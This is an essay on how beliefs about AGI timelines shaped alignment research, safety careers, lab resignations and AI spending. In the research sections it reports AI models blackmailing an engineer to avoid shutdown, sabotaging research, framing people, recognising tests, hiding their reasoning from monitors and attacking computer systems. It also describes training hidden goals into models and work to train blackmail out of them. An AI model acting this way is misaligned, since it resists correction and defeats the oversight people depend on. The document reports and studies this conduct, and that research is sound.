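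It is hard to find a definition that real machines fit. Standard models of rational belief, for instance, assume that the true state of the world is among the possibilities an agent considers, but no agent can hold a complete model of a world larger than itself. In 2020, the mathematicians Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were developing a framework called infra-Bayesianism to describe reasoning without that assumption. Like most theory of this kind, their work was several steps away from a practical result such as a working off switch.

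An experimenter might tell an existing language model that it works for a fictional company, let it discover that an engineer plans to shut it down, and give it a chance to blackmail the engineer. They would count how often it does so, change its training and count again. This takes weeks, but the result applies only to that model and perhaps to closely related ones.

Suppose the theory would take 15 years and has a 20 per cent chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by 30 percentage points, an average reduction of 6 points. The experiments would take a year and cut the risk by 4 points if AGI resembles today's models, which is likely if it arrives in three years. If it arrives in 30 years, its design may be so different that the experiments cut the risk by only 1 point.

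| Average cut in risk, percentage points | AGI in 3 years | AGI in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 0 | 6 |
| Experiments | 4 | 1 |

The theory is the better project to start if AGI is 30 years away, and the experiments can wait for models that are more like AGI. But if AGI is three years away, only the experiments will finish in time. A researcher who is unsure which of the two dates is right should choose the experiments if they think the early one is more than about 56 per cent likely.

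That threshold depends heavily on how promising the theory looks. If the theory had a 5 per cent chance of working instead of 20, the experiments would be the better choice at any probability above 11 per cent. So a researcher may give up on theory either because AGI seems closer or because the theory is going badly, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which.

### MIRI runs out of time

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was the main organisation pursuing the theoretical approach. From 2013 it concentrated on the mathematics of agents. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to work that involved more engineering. It was looking for a new way to build AI that would be easier to align, without relying on gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of parameters that developers use to train nearly all modern models.

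In December 2020, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced that this programme had "largely failed". He wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that part of the reason was a sense that its researchers were "moving too slowly, given our sense of how far off AGI may be". He wrote that the whole field was "working under a deadline", so it was better to abandon slow work than to finish it after the first AGI was built.

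Soares gave no date, but he was probably working with a much shorter timeline than Metaculus forecasters, who still expected general AI around 2070. But he also did not know whether the programme had failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Any of these would lower the odds of success and so count against continuing, even with decades to go.

MIRI turned to politics rather than to experiments on language models. Its leaders were pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen, and had spent two years looking for a better plan. Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) that MIRI would try to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It would still fund some research but ranked it below policy and communication, because it doubted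 that technical work would "have time to bear fruit" without a halt. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) likewise described the organisation as "increasingly pessimistic that humanity will be able to solve the alignment problem in time".

Bourgon also published the results of an autumn 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers. Their median estimate of the time until AGI was nine years and the mean was 14.6 years, with one outlier at 52.

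MIRI turned to policy in 2023 partly because it saw a small chance of getting the extra time it had wanted for years. Bourgon wrote that its timelines had already been short, although GPT-4 made some colleagues more pessimistic, and that the reaction of the public and politicians surprised them. An article in *TIME* by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a Senate forum that year, Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

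One colleague disagreed in a footnote to Bourgon's announcement, where they said they thought MIRI's real advantage was still research, and that it should hire more experimental researchers and produce evidence that would convince regulators and laboratories. MIRI's leaders instead became more pessimistic, and by December MIRI (2024) was telling supporters that the work had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

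### A four-year deadline at OpenAI

OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from a similar forecast and tried to finish the research before superintelligence arrived. In July 2023, the company announced a team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* said that superintelligence seemed far off but "could arrive this decade". Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would lead the team, and OpenAI promised them 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured so far.

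The team did not plan to solve the whole problem itself. It wanted to build an AI system that was about as good at alignment research as a person, make sure that this system was trustworthy, and then have it work out how to align something much smarter. As Leike told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he wanted a result "we can still realistically use, even if AI progress actually happens really fast". He worked backwards from mid-2027:

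- By mid-2025, the team would know which techniques could make an automated researcher trustworthy.
- By mid-2026, it would have mostly finished building that researcher.
- By mid-2027, it would have used it to solve the problem for superintelligence.

OpenAI's plan depended on better models arriving within about three years. Leike's colleagues had tried using GPT-4 for alignment research and found it "just not very useful". Leike said that if those models arrived later, the problem would also be less urgent.

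The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen sources who said that the team had never received anything close to the promised computing power and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Nobody had specified whether the promise meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or something else. OpenAI told Axios that it had begun integrating the work more deeply into its research teams weeks earlier.

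The end of the team shifted OpenAI's safety work toward the near term. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded to Leike's resignation by promising rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop", with more attention to the models OpenAI was developing and less to theories about later ones. But the end of the team was not a verdict on the four-year forecast. Most of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of computing power got worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and lost his influence, though one said it had existed from the start. In June 2024, the month after he resigned, Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence.

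### Plans for two or three years

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked in January 2025 what a laboratory should do if it was certain of building AGI by 2027 and would accept a delay of at most three months. His median forecast for when an AI system could replace a top researcher at a leading laboratory was 2027.

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025) explicitly linked the choice of research methods to timelines. "If we only have 2-3 years until AGI", he wrote, it is reasonable to assume that no branch of alignment research will have a major breakthrough, so developers would have to rely on somewhat better versions of their existing tools. At a minimum, he wanted to ensure that nobody could steal the AI's weights and that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research was not secretly working against its developers. He compared the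 plan to fitting a car with brakes before anyone had thought about seat belts or airbags.

Google DeepMind reasoned similarly in its April 2025 paper on AGI safety. The company thought powerful AI could plausibly exist by 2030, so it prioritized safety measures that developers could quickly add to their existing training methods.

One reply to Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* objected that his plan left the whole problem to the laboratories by assuming that governments would not act in time. Another reader thought a couple of his measures would probably be enough for the first AI researcher, so he was wrong to call them all essential. Hobbhahn accepted this and said he had meant that leaving any of them out would be too risky, not that it would certainly end in disaster.

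### Interpretability judged by its uses

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. For several years, their most ambitious aim was to reverse-engineer a network completely, identifying what each component does. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had given up that aim.

Its members had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features that people can hopefully recognise. They judged each version by how closely it reproduced the original activity. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) now consider that measure a mistake, because they could not learn from a smaller error what the tool was good for. They learned much more when they later tried it on practical tasks. It was good at uncovering things nobody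 had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has information about. They had also predicted that detectors built with it would handle unfamiliar data better than simpler ones, but this turned out to be mostly false.

Some alignment researchers now begin with a problem that matters for AGI and find a task on current models that stands in for it. Their favourite example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of bad behaviour in the usual alignment tests was zero, but the model had become good at recognising tests. To suppress this recognition, researchers compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts, treated the difference as its representation of "this is a test", and subtracted it while the model worked. The rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders, on which the field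 had spent years, did no better than this simple subtraction.

Nanda and colleagues give timelines as one reason for the change. They think AGI could well arrive within two to five years, and they "particularly value work that pays off in that window" because they consider early arrival the most important scenario to influence. But they would still want frequent feedback from experiments "even if AGI is 20 years away", because they think research without it rarely makes progress. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers do this kind of interpretability work.

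The same urgency can also support the more ambitious aim. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued in a 2025 essay that researchers had a real chance of understanding AI systems "before models reach an overwhelming level of power". But Anthropic's interpretability team later made a shift similar to DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks and now favours work that will help immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

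### What the experiments look like

Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as the government tests of whether it could copy itself. Others measure how it tends to behave, such as whether it gives honest advice. In an interview with Qureshi, Owain Evans, who studies unexpected effects of training, described a failure of honesty. When people asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if they mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not if they mentioned Google or OpenAI instead.

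Researchers can study a failure that they only suspect could happen by building a model that has it. They call this a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists breed to study a disease. Leike wanted to train a model to lie consistently for a harmless goal, such as getting a person to say a catchphrase, and then see whether his team's tests would catch it. He compared this to paying someone to get past a building's security and shake your hand. In a study that Nanda and colleagues describe, one group trained a hidden goal into a model and another group practised finding it. The first group knew the goal, so the second group's answer could be checked, but a goal trained in on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one that develops by accident.

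Other researchers work on how developers can safely use a powerful model that they do not fully trust.

### Training a model not to blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several developers would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The paper's co-authors include Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who was doing theoretical work at MIRI in 2020.

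The researchers measured how often the model misbehaved in three scenarios, in which it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They then trained copies of it on different sets of examples. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
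| The same kind of examples, with the AI explaining its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training the model on examples of the right behaviour in situations almost the same as the test helped surprisingly little. Examples that also gave good reasons for the behaviour worked much better. The most efficient training used conversations in which the user had the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. Although these conversations did not resemble the test, they matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

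Kutasov and colleagues also ran the models through a separate, broader assessment, and the model trained on advice conversations again behaved best. Training on near-copies of the original test helped less. It can even do harm, because it improves the test score without making the model much better elsewhere, so the developer can no longer rely on the test to detect the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

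In a further experiment, researchers trained a model on stories about AI systems that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and act. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the training text had nothing to do with blackmail. This was a large improvement, but the model was still far from trustworthy.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

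Leike and Hobbhahn expected AI to do most of the remaining research. If AI systems handle 99 per cent of the tasks in a project, each person can get through up to 100 times as much work, and at 99.9 per cent, up to 1,000 times as much. Hobbhahn imagined a model that would do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year.

Early attempts to use AI for alignment research had modest results. OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation of what every neuron in the much older GPT-2 responds to, and most of the explanations were poor. By 2026, AI was more useful. In the blackmail experiment, Claude wrote the advice conversations and then revised its own answers to fit the constitution. When the researchers left out the final revision, the misbehaviour rate rose from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent. People still chose the question and designed the experiment. Leike considered this the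 more important part to automate, since he expected the wider industry to automate running experiments anyway.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Leike, said that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be clever, creative and expert in how AI systems deceive people, which already sounds dangerous. He asked what would be left for it to solve if researchers could make it trustworthy. Leike replied that it could do a lot of good through small, self-contained tasks that don't require long-term goals of its own. He also said that at first it would only have to align a slightly better version of itself, not a superintelligence.

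Leike also argued that if AI sped up all research equally, alignment would gain more than work on stronger models, because far fewer people worked on it. But automated researchers need chips. Leike himself said that you could get more of these researchers just by buying GPUs, and his own team could not get the chips it had been promised. If a laboratory divides its automated researchers between safety and capability work as it now divides its computing power, the balance between the two may stay much the same.

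### The part played by better models

Researchers might have moved to experiments regardless of their timelines, because newer models gave them something to experiment on. In 2020, no language model could work through a company's emails and then attempt blackmail. Nanda and colleagues say that recent models, unlike earlier ones, show signs of scheming and of faking good behaviour, which makes old questions testable. OpenAI gave the same reason in 2023, when it wrote that "today's models" could help to study many problems of superintelligence.

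Commercial demand also moved alignment research toward current models. In 2022, OpenAI's alignment team had one group working on current models and another on problems that did not exist yet. After ChatGPT succeeded, the work on current models spread to other teams and grew to involve more than a hundred people, by Leike's estimate, because customers wanted a well-behaved product. This demand probably increased near-term alignment work at OpenAI far more than any forecast of AGI did.

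Better models do not fully explain the move toward near-term empirical work, however. Soares cited a deadline when he gave up on his research programme in 2020, at a time when there was little to experiment on. OpenAI based its 2023 plan on an automated researcher, a role its best model could not yet fill. Expectations about future AI are the most natural explanation for both decisions.

The later decisions fit the capability explanation better. DeepMind's interpretability team would have made roughly the same change with a 20-year timeline. Lindsey mostly cites present problems. Claude had attacked real computer systems, Anthropic needed to find out why, and its models were becoming harder to monitor. A team that expected AGI in 2060 would also have had to investigate those incidents, but it would probably have kept more people on the long-term agenda, and it would have had little reason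 to plan for AI systems that replace its own staff.

### Whether the lessons carry over

The main objection to near-term experiments is that AGI may not behave like the models of 2026. OpenAI itself gave a reason for this in its 2023 announcement. Developers correct today's models by having people judge their answers, but people will not be able to judge the work of a system much smarter than they are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger argues that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", but that the hard part is still to come.

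Some methods have already begun to fail. Alignment tests became less informative once models could recognise them. Hobbhahn's first recommendation was to keep models reasoning in readable text, even if this doubled the cost of running them. Less than two years later, Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

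Even within one model, what training teaches does not always carry over to new situations. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Seven months earlier, Kutasov and colleagues at the same company had found training that did generalise, although their first attempt, which used examples close to the test, generalised badly. Together, these findings suggest that good generalisation is possible but that developers cannot yet count on it. Evans likewise thinks that the effects of narrow training in good behaviour may spread to other situations, but that current methods are nowhere near reliable enough for AGI.

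Experimenters can reply that researchers can work towards superintelligence in small steps. If each generation of models is only a little more capable than the last, researchers can check which methods still work and replace the ones that have stopped working, as Anthropic did when Claude learned to spot its tests. Nanda and colleagues recommend waiting if current models are too weak to stand in for the real problem. Both replies depend on gradual progress. If AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, the gap between generations could become too wide for this step-by-step approach, and there may be no time to wait.

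### The case for theory

Theory looks attractive because a proof about all agents would still hold when the next model came out, while experimental results might not. Theory can also tell experimenters what to look for. In 2020, MIRI's annual review listed an essay on whether ordinary training might produce a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. Leike later wanted to build such a model on purpose. Without the theory, a laboratory might have seen good test results and never asked whether the model was pretending.

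Leike expects a solution people really trust to look very different from current methods, and hopes it will include mathematical guarantees. In his plan, the theory comes later and AI systems do much of it. If they can do that work, someone who starts a 15-year theoretical project in 2026 may finish after AI systems have already done the same work.

MIRI's history is the best argument on the other side. Its researchers had enough money and worked on alignment theory for longer than almost anyone, but its leaders still lost hope in the main programme. The researchers had also been looking for a kind of AI that did not rely on gradient descent, and the industry went on to build its most powerful systems with gradient descent. Theory can therefore also fail to carry over if the machines people build do not fit its definitions. Nanda and colleagues compare basic research without clear milestones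 to "fumbling in the dark".

MIRI's leaders could answer that the experiments are no closer to success. Bourgon wrote that most of the field was working on questions that either had little to do with the main difficulty or assumed it away. A laboratory can reduce misbehaviour in three fictional scenarios from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent and still not know whether the model would let people switch it off if it could stop them.

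A field with hundreds of researchers can pursue several approaches at once, and AGI may still be far enough away for at least some slow theoretical work to pay off. Theory may also be better suited than experiments to research done by AI systems, because a computer can check a proof whether or not anyone trusts its author. But a computer can only check that the conclusion follows from the definitions. Researchers will probably still need experiments to judge whether the agent in the proof resembles the real AI system.

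## Career decisions under short timelines

Someone who wants to work on AI safety has to decide when to stop preparing and start. Years of study can make later work better, but they are wasted if AGI arrives before that work begins.

### A five-year doctorate

Suppose a graduate could either take a job in AI safety today and produce one unit of useful work a year, or spend five years on a doctorate and then produce two units a year. Only work they finish before AGI arrives counts.

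| Time until AGI | Start work now | Doctorate, with no useful work until it ends | Doctorate, with half a unit a year during it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 years | 10 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 25 years | 25 | 40 | 42.5 |

If the student produces nothing useful during the doctorate, the two choices are equal when AGI is ten years away. If the student produces half a unit a year, they are equal at seven and a half years. But people also learn at work. If job experience raised output by 10 per cent a year, with or without a doctorate, then a doctorate with no useful work during it would be the better choice only if AGI were at least about 15 years away.

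Nobody knows which row of the table applies. A graduate who thought the three horizons equally likely would expect 13 units from starting now and about 16.7 from the unproductive doctorate, so the doctorate would be the better choice, despite a one-in-three chance of achieving nothing. The leverage argument would change this only if a year of work were worth at least 3.75 times as much in the four-year case as in the other two. A student can also leave a doctorate early if AGI starts to look close, which makes studying less risky than the table implies.

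In late 2025, MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They were short of senior people who could supervise others, and expected to need fewer junior staff for technical work within two to five years as AI took over more of it. They thought research judgement would become more important. A doctorate may teach that judgement, but the employers trusted a recommendation from a colleague they knew more than a qualification. These were impressions from a small group, and the forecast about junior jobs depends on AI progressing as they expected.

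### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to put its new effort into helping people work on the transition to a world with AGI. The charity already knew about the danger, having ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. It wrote that AGI by 2030 was plausible, "much sooner than most of us would have predicted 5 years ago", and that there was still time to influence it before laws and norms were settled. This is a fairly clear case of a belief about timelines changing an organization's priorities, although the charity based its forecast partly on the speed of recent AI progress.

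It planned to do more headhunting for AI roles, publish almost nothing new on topics unrelated to AGI, and do little or no research into careers in other fields. It also cut back its work on building the effective altruism community. It kept its old articles online, went ahead with a book version of its general career guide, and continued to list jobs outside AI, though it became more selective about them. Biosecurity and nuclear weapons stayed within its scope where they overlapped with AI. It still did not think everyone who wanted to do good should work on AI.

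One reader objected that the charity was giving up the trust and name recognition it had built over 13 years as a source of advice on many causes, and that smaller projects could not quickly replace these. The reader wanted it to launch the AGI work under a separate name. The reader also argued that if AGI was only five years away, people who had spent their careers on nuclear risk needed to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast.

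The charity replied that it had considered a separate website and might still create one. It said its existing site did not convey how urgent it thought AI was, and it wanted to be honest with readers about that. This is a good reason to state its view prominently, but the charity could have done so and still researched other careers. A separate name would also have limited the damage to its reputation if the forecast turned out badly wrong.

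80,000 Hours said it was open to changing its mind but would have a "reasonably high threshold" for doing so. It planned to identify signs that the strategy was failing, but it named none in its announcement and did not commit to reversing course if forecasts lengthened by a given amount. Metaculus forecasts lengthened during 2025. Some time after January 2026, the charity changed "AGI by 2030" on its page to "AGI within the next decade" and disclosed the change in a footnote. It kept the same strategy, which is consistent because its reasoning requires only a substantial chance of AGI within about ten years. However, a reader who gave up a five-year course because of the original date cannot revise that decision as easily as the charity revised its page.

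### How many people changed course

The best counts come from lists of AI safety organisations and from MATS's admissions records.

| | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff in technical AI safety | about 300 | about 600 | |
| Full-time staff in AI safety policy, governance and advocacy | about 100 | about 500 | |
| Share of applicants MATS accepted for its summer programme | 33% | 4.3% | 5.7% |

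The staff figures are rough estimates. They leave out many academics and people whose employers do not describe their work as AI safety, but include some staff at broader institutes who work on other subjects. ChatGPT and the new government bodies, which hired some of these people, probably caused much of the fivefold growth in policy work.

Interest in joining the AI safety field has grown faster than the field itself. In summer 2026, 2,203 people applied to MATS and 126 received offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Of those who applied, 1,683 were interested in empirical research and 687 in theory, with some choosing both. *AI safety undervalues founders*, by one of the people behind MATS, reports that applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year, but the number of researchers it placed in the field only 1.25-fold. At those rates, the number of applicants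 per placed researcher would triple in three years.

Applying takes little effort and does not reveal the applicant's timeline. People's later work is better evidence of commitment. MATS says that 80 per cent of the fellows who finished before 2025 now work in AI safety or security, though some of them would have done so without the fellowship.

The evidence on mid-career changes is anecdotal. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. The professionals are not a representative sample, because most came forward after reading an earlier article. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs. Job losses in government, charities and large technology companies had also left experienced people looking for work. One employer received 670 applications for a single post, yet positions often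 stayed open for months. One candidate went through eight stages of selection over eight months, which is a long time in a field where people think AGI could be two or three years away.

News stories describe students leaving their degrees because of their beliefs about AI, but there is apparently no reliable count of how many have done so. Forbes reported in August 2025 that one student had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for fear of dying before graduation because of AGI, and that another had left Harvard to work at Redwood Research.

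Pay gives people a reason to leave university that has nothing to do with AGI. In 2025, the *New York Times* reported that Meta had offered about $250 million over four years to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had left a doctoral program. Altman, who was competing with Meta for staff, said it had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Very few people received such offers. A researcher could accept one whether they expected AGI in 2028 or 2080, and the company may be paying for skills it can use immediately.

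### Staying at a laboratory or leaving

Many of the best-paid jobs in AI are at the companies that safety researchers worry about most. People who take these jobs can test unreleased models, see problems before the public does and argue against a dangerous launch. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety tests that the company's own employees ran.

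Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic in September 2026, having decided that influence from inside was not enough. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible.

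Two senior colleagues supported parts of his account but stayed at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. They could say this in public without resigning, which supports the case for staying. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading laboratories had also signed a letter calling for ways to slow automated AI development. Partly in response, Nolan reports, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their agents' attacks. But on 28 August, OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than Astra.

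David Robinson left OpenAI a month after Coxon's resignation. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In *The Atlantic*, he argued that releasing products and then fixing their faults "guarantees periodic failures", and that these were getting bigger, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reported. He wanted laboratories to copy nuclear power stations, where layers of backup stop one mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

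Coxon's resignation is better evidence than Robinson's that beliefs about timelines affected career decisions. Coxon was worried about a superintelligence that did not yet exist. Robinson pointed to failures that had already happened, including the breach of Hugging Face, and someone who expected AGI in 2060 could have resigned over those too.

On 8 October, Bengio published an open letter titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". He accepted that employees had access to information and resources that outsiders lacked, but argued that their safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' wish to make the next model easier to ship. He also warned them about motivated reasoning, writing that for years he had played down the risks of AI so that he could continue the work he loved. He also used the letter to recruit for LawZero, a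 non-profit he runs that is trying to build safer AI.

Whether one person should leave depends on how good their replacement would be. Suppose a safety researcher does 10 units of useful work a year at a laboratory and could do 5 at an outside organisation that would otherwise leave the post empty. Leaving raises the combined total from 10 to 13 if the laboratory's replacement would do 8 units, but lowers it to 9 if the replacement would do only 4. Junior researchers are probably easy to replace, given how many people apply to MATS. Experienced researchers are harder to replace, but outside organisations also need them most. If hundreds left together, as Bengio wants, the laboratories might struggle to replace them all.

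The calculation is different for someone like Coxon, who worked on training models. If a person thinks that work is dangerous, a less able replacement is an advantage because the work goes more slowly.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join the independent evaluation group METR. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feared that they might take part in enormous harm by continuing their work, but also that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. Benton thinks AI agents could be smarter than any living person within a couple of years, and that a laboratory could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He considered outside scrutiny scarcer than safety work inside the laboratories.

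### Whether worried people sped up AI

The harshest criticism of safety-minded people at AI laboratories is that they helped to bring AGI closer. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, Leike and Legg, published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour, which interested them partly as a safety method. OpenAI later used a version of it to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off much of the commercial race. Safety work is still hard to separate from capabilities work, a problem that Ryan Kidd of MATS discusses in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

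Anthropic is the more important case. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, largely because they were worried about safety, and by 2026 it was earning more than OpenAI. Its success gives OpenAI a reason to hurry and investors another way to fund larger models.

Defenders of these founders can reply that powerful AI was coming anyway. Google had its own large language models before ChatGPT, and the chips and basic methods were available to anyone with enough money. Anthropic also held back an early version of Claude in 2022 to avoid adding to the race. Its researchers have since published evidence of blackmail and other misbehaviour by its models, which a company less interested in safety might never have looked for. In 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman backed the plan. Such a call is more persuasive from someone who runs a leading laboratory, although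 Anthropic continued to develop stronger models.

Safety-minded founders and staff probably sped up AI development somewhat, but nobody can observe how fast it would have gone without them. About 1,100 people worked on AI safety in 2025, so if Anthropic's existence brought AGI forward by even one year, the field lost at least 1,100 person-years of research and policy work. Anthropic's founders would have to show that having a more careful company at the front is worth more than that lost work.

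## Separating the effects of beliefs from those of capability and revenue

The effect of shorter timelines is easiest to see in periods when changes in spending did not match changes in forecasts. In 2023, forecasts shortened sharply, but the five largest spenders' capex stayed flat. In the second half of 2025, many forecasts lengthened, but capex kept rising.

### What a new model changes

A new model can do things that earlier models could not, it earns its developer more money, and it changes what people expect of later models. Any of these changes could lead a company to build a data centre, a minister to propose a law or a student to leave university.

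Beliefs, capability and revenue also affect one another. For example, better models bring in more revenue. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the group behind *AI 2027*, the leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from about 40 benchmarks. That index is now rising by about 15 points a year, so capability and revenue have risen almost together.

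Revenue and spending can also change forecasts. The same group now uses revenue as one of three ways to predict when AI will be able to automate coding. One of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, listed higher capex expectations among the factors the group had not yet included in its model. A correlation between spending and short timelines could therefore arise partly because spending shortens timelines.

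Suppose each new model adds $10 billion to annual AI revenue and brings the median forecast for AGI one year closer, and companies then raise their annual spending on data centres by $20 billion. The companies could be responding only to revenue, only to the forecast, or to any mixture of the two, and more models of the same kind would not help to choose between these explanations. A year in which revenue rose by $10 billion but the forecast moved one year later would help, because companies that cared only about revenue would spend $20 billion more, while companies that cared only about the forecast would spend $20 billion less.

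A new capability can also have an effect by changing what people believe. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade of work. Two months later, after trying some newer agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" (Wiblin, 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). The new agents changed both how Karpathy could work and what he expected of AI.

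If a company spends $20 billion more after seeing a new model, but would have spent only $12 billion more had it kept its old forecast, the other $8 billion is a belief effect. The whole $20 billion counts as an effect of better AI, because the belief effect would not exist without the model. Only the $8 billion counts when estimating how much less the company would have spent if it had seen the same AI and stayed sceptical.

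Beliefs about timelines can also change without any change in AI systems. The *AI 2027* forecasters' first model did not account for improvements to AI becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Correcting this lengthened their timelines by one to two years, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026). Such a correction would be ideal for measuring the effect of beliefs if anyone with a large budget had acted on it.

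### Five tests for a belief effect

The easiest way to test whether beliefs about timelines influenced a decision is to look at the reasons people give. In February 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo expected to need some money within three years "because that's about when we get to 50% chance of AGI", according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). A personal decision explained like this is good evidence of such influence. Stated reasons are weaker evidence when the speaker wants something from the audience, as with an executive on an earnings call or a laboratory raising money.

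Another test is whether people act before the revenue arrives. In February 2024, Amazon's Andy Jassy told analysts that revenue from generative AI was still "relatively small" within a cloud business earning $100 billion a year. On the same call, his finance chief said that capital spending would rise that year, primarily because of generative AI (MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*). Amazon was clearly spending in expectation of future revenue, but the tens of billions of dollars Jassy expected over several years do not require AGI. For a government, the equivalent test is whether it acts before any harm occurs.

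The same problem applies to the much larger sums of 2026. In July, Wiblin put the industry's AI capex for the year at $600 billion and estimated that it would have to bring in about $600 billion of revenue annually, because chips have a limited life. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for combined annualized revenue of more than $200 billion by the end of the year. Other customers buy computing power too, but much of the remaining revenue has to come from growth. Wiblin thought another couple of years of current trends might produce enough growth, even without superintelligence.

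Comparing people who have the same evidence but different beliefs removes some of this ambiguity, because capability and revenue are the same for all of them. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. In 2021, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2029, while Eli Lifland, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, had a median of 2060. These comparisons are hard to interpret because people choose their jobs and colleagues, which then influence their beliefs. Lifland's median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, at least partly because he spent time around people with shorter timelines. If safety researchers have shorter timelines than other programmers, they may have held those beliefs before taking the job or acquired them through it.

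Periods when beliefs and capability diverged provide a test like the imaginary year above, but they are rare and show only which influence was stronger. If revenue grows tenfold while forecasts lengthen by two years, for example, spending will probably rise even if forecasts matter a good deal. Public forecasts may also differ from those of the people who set budgets.

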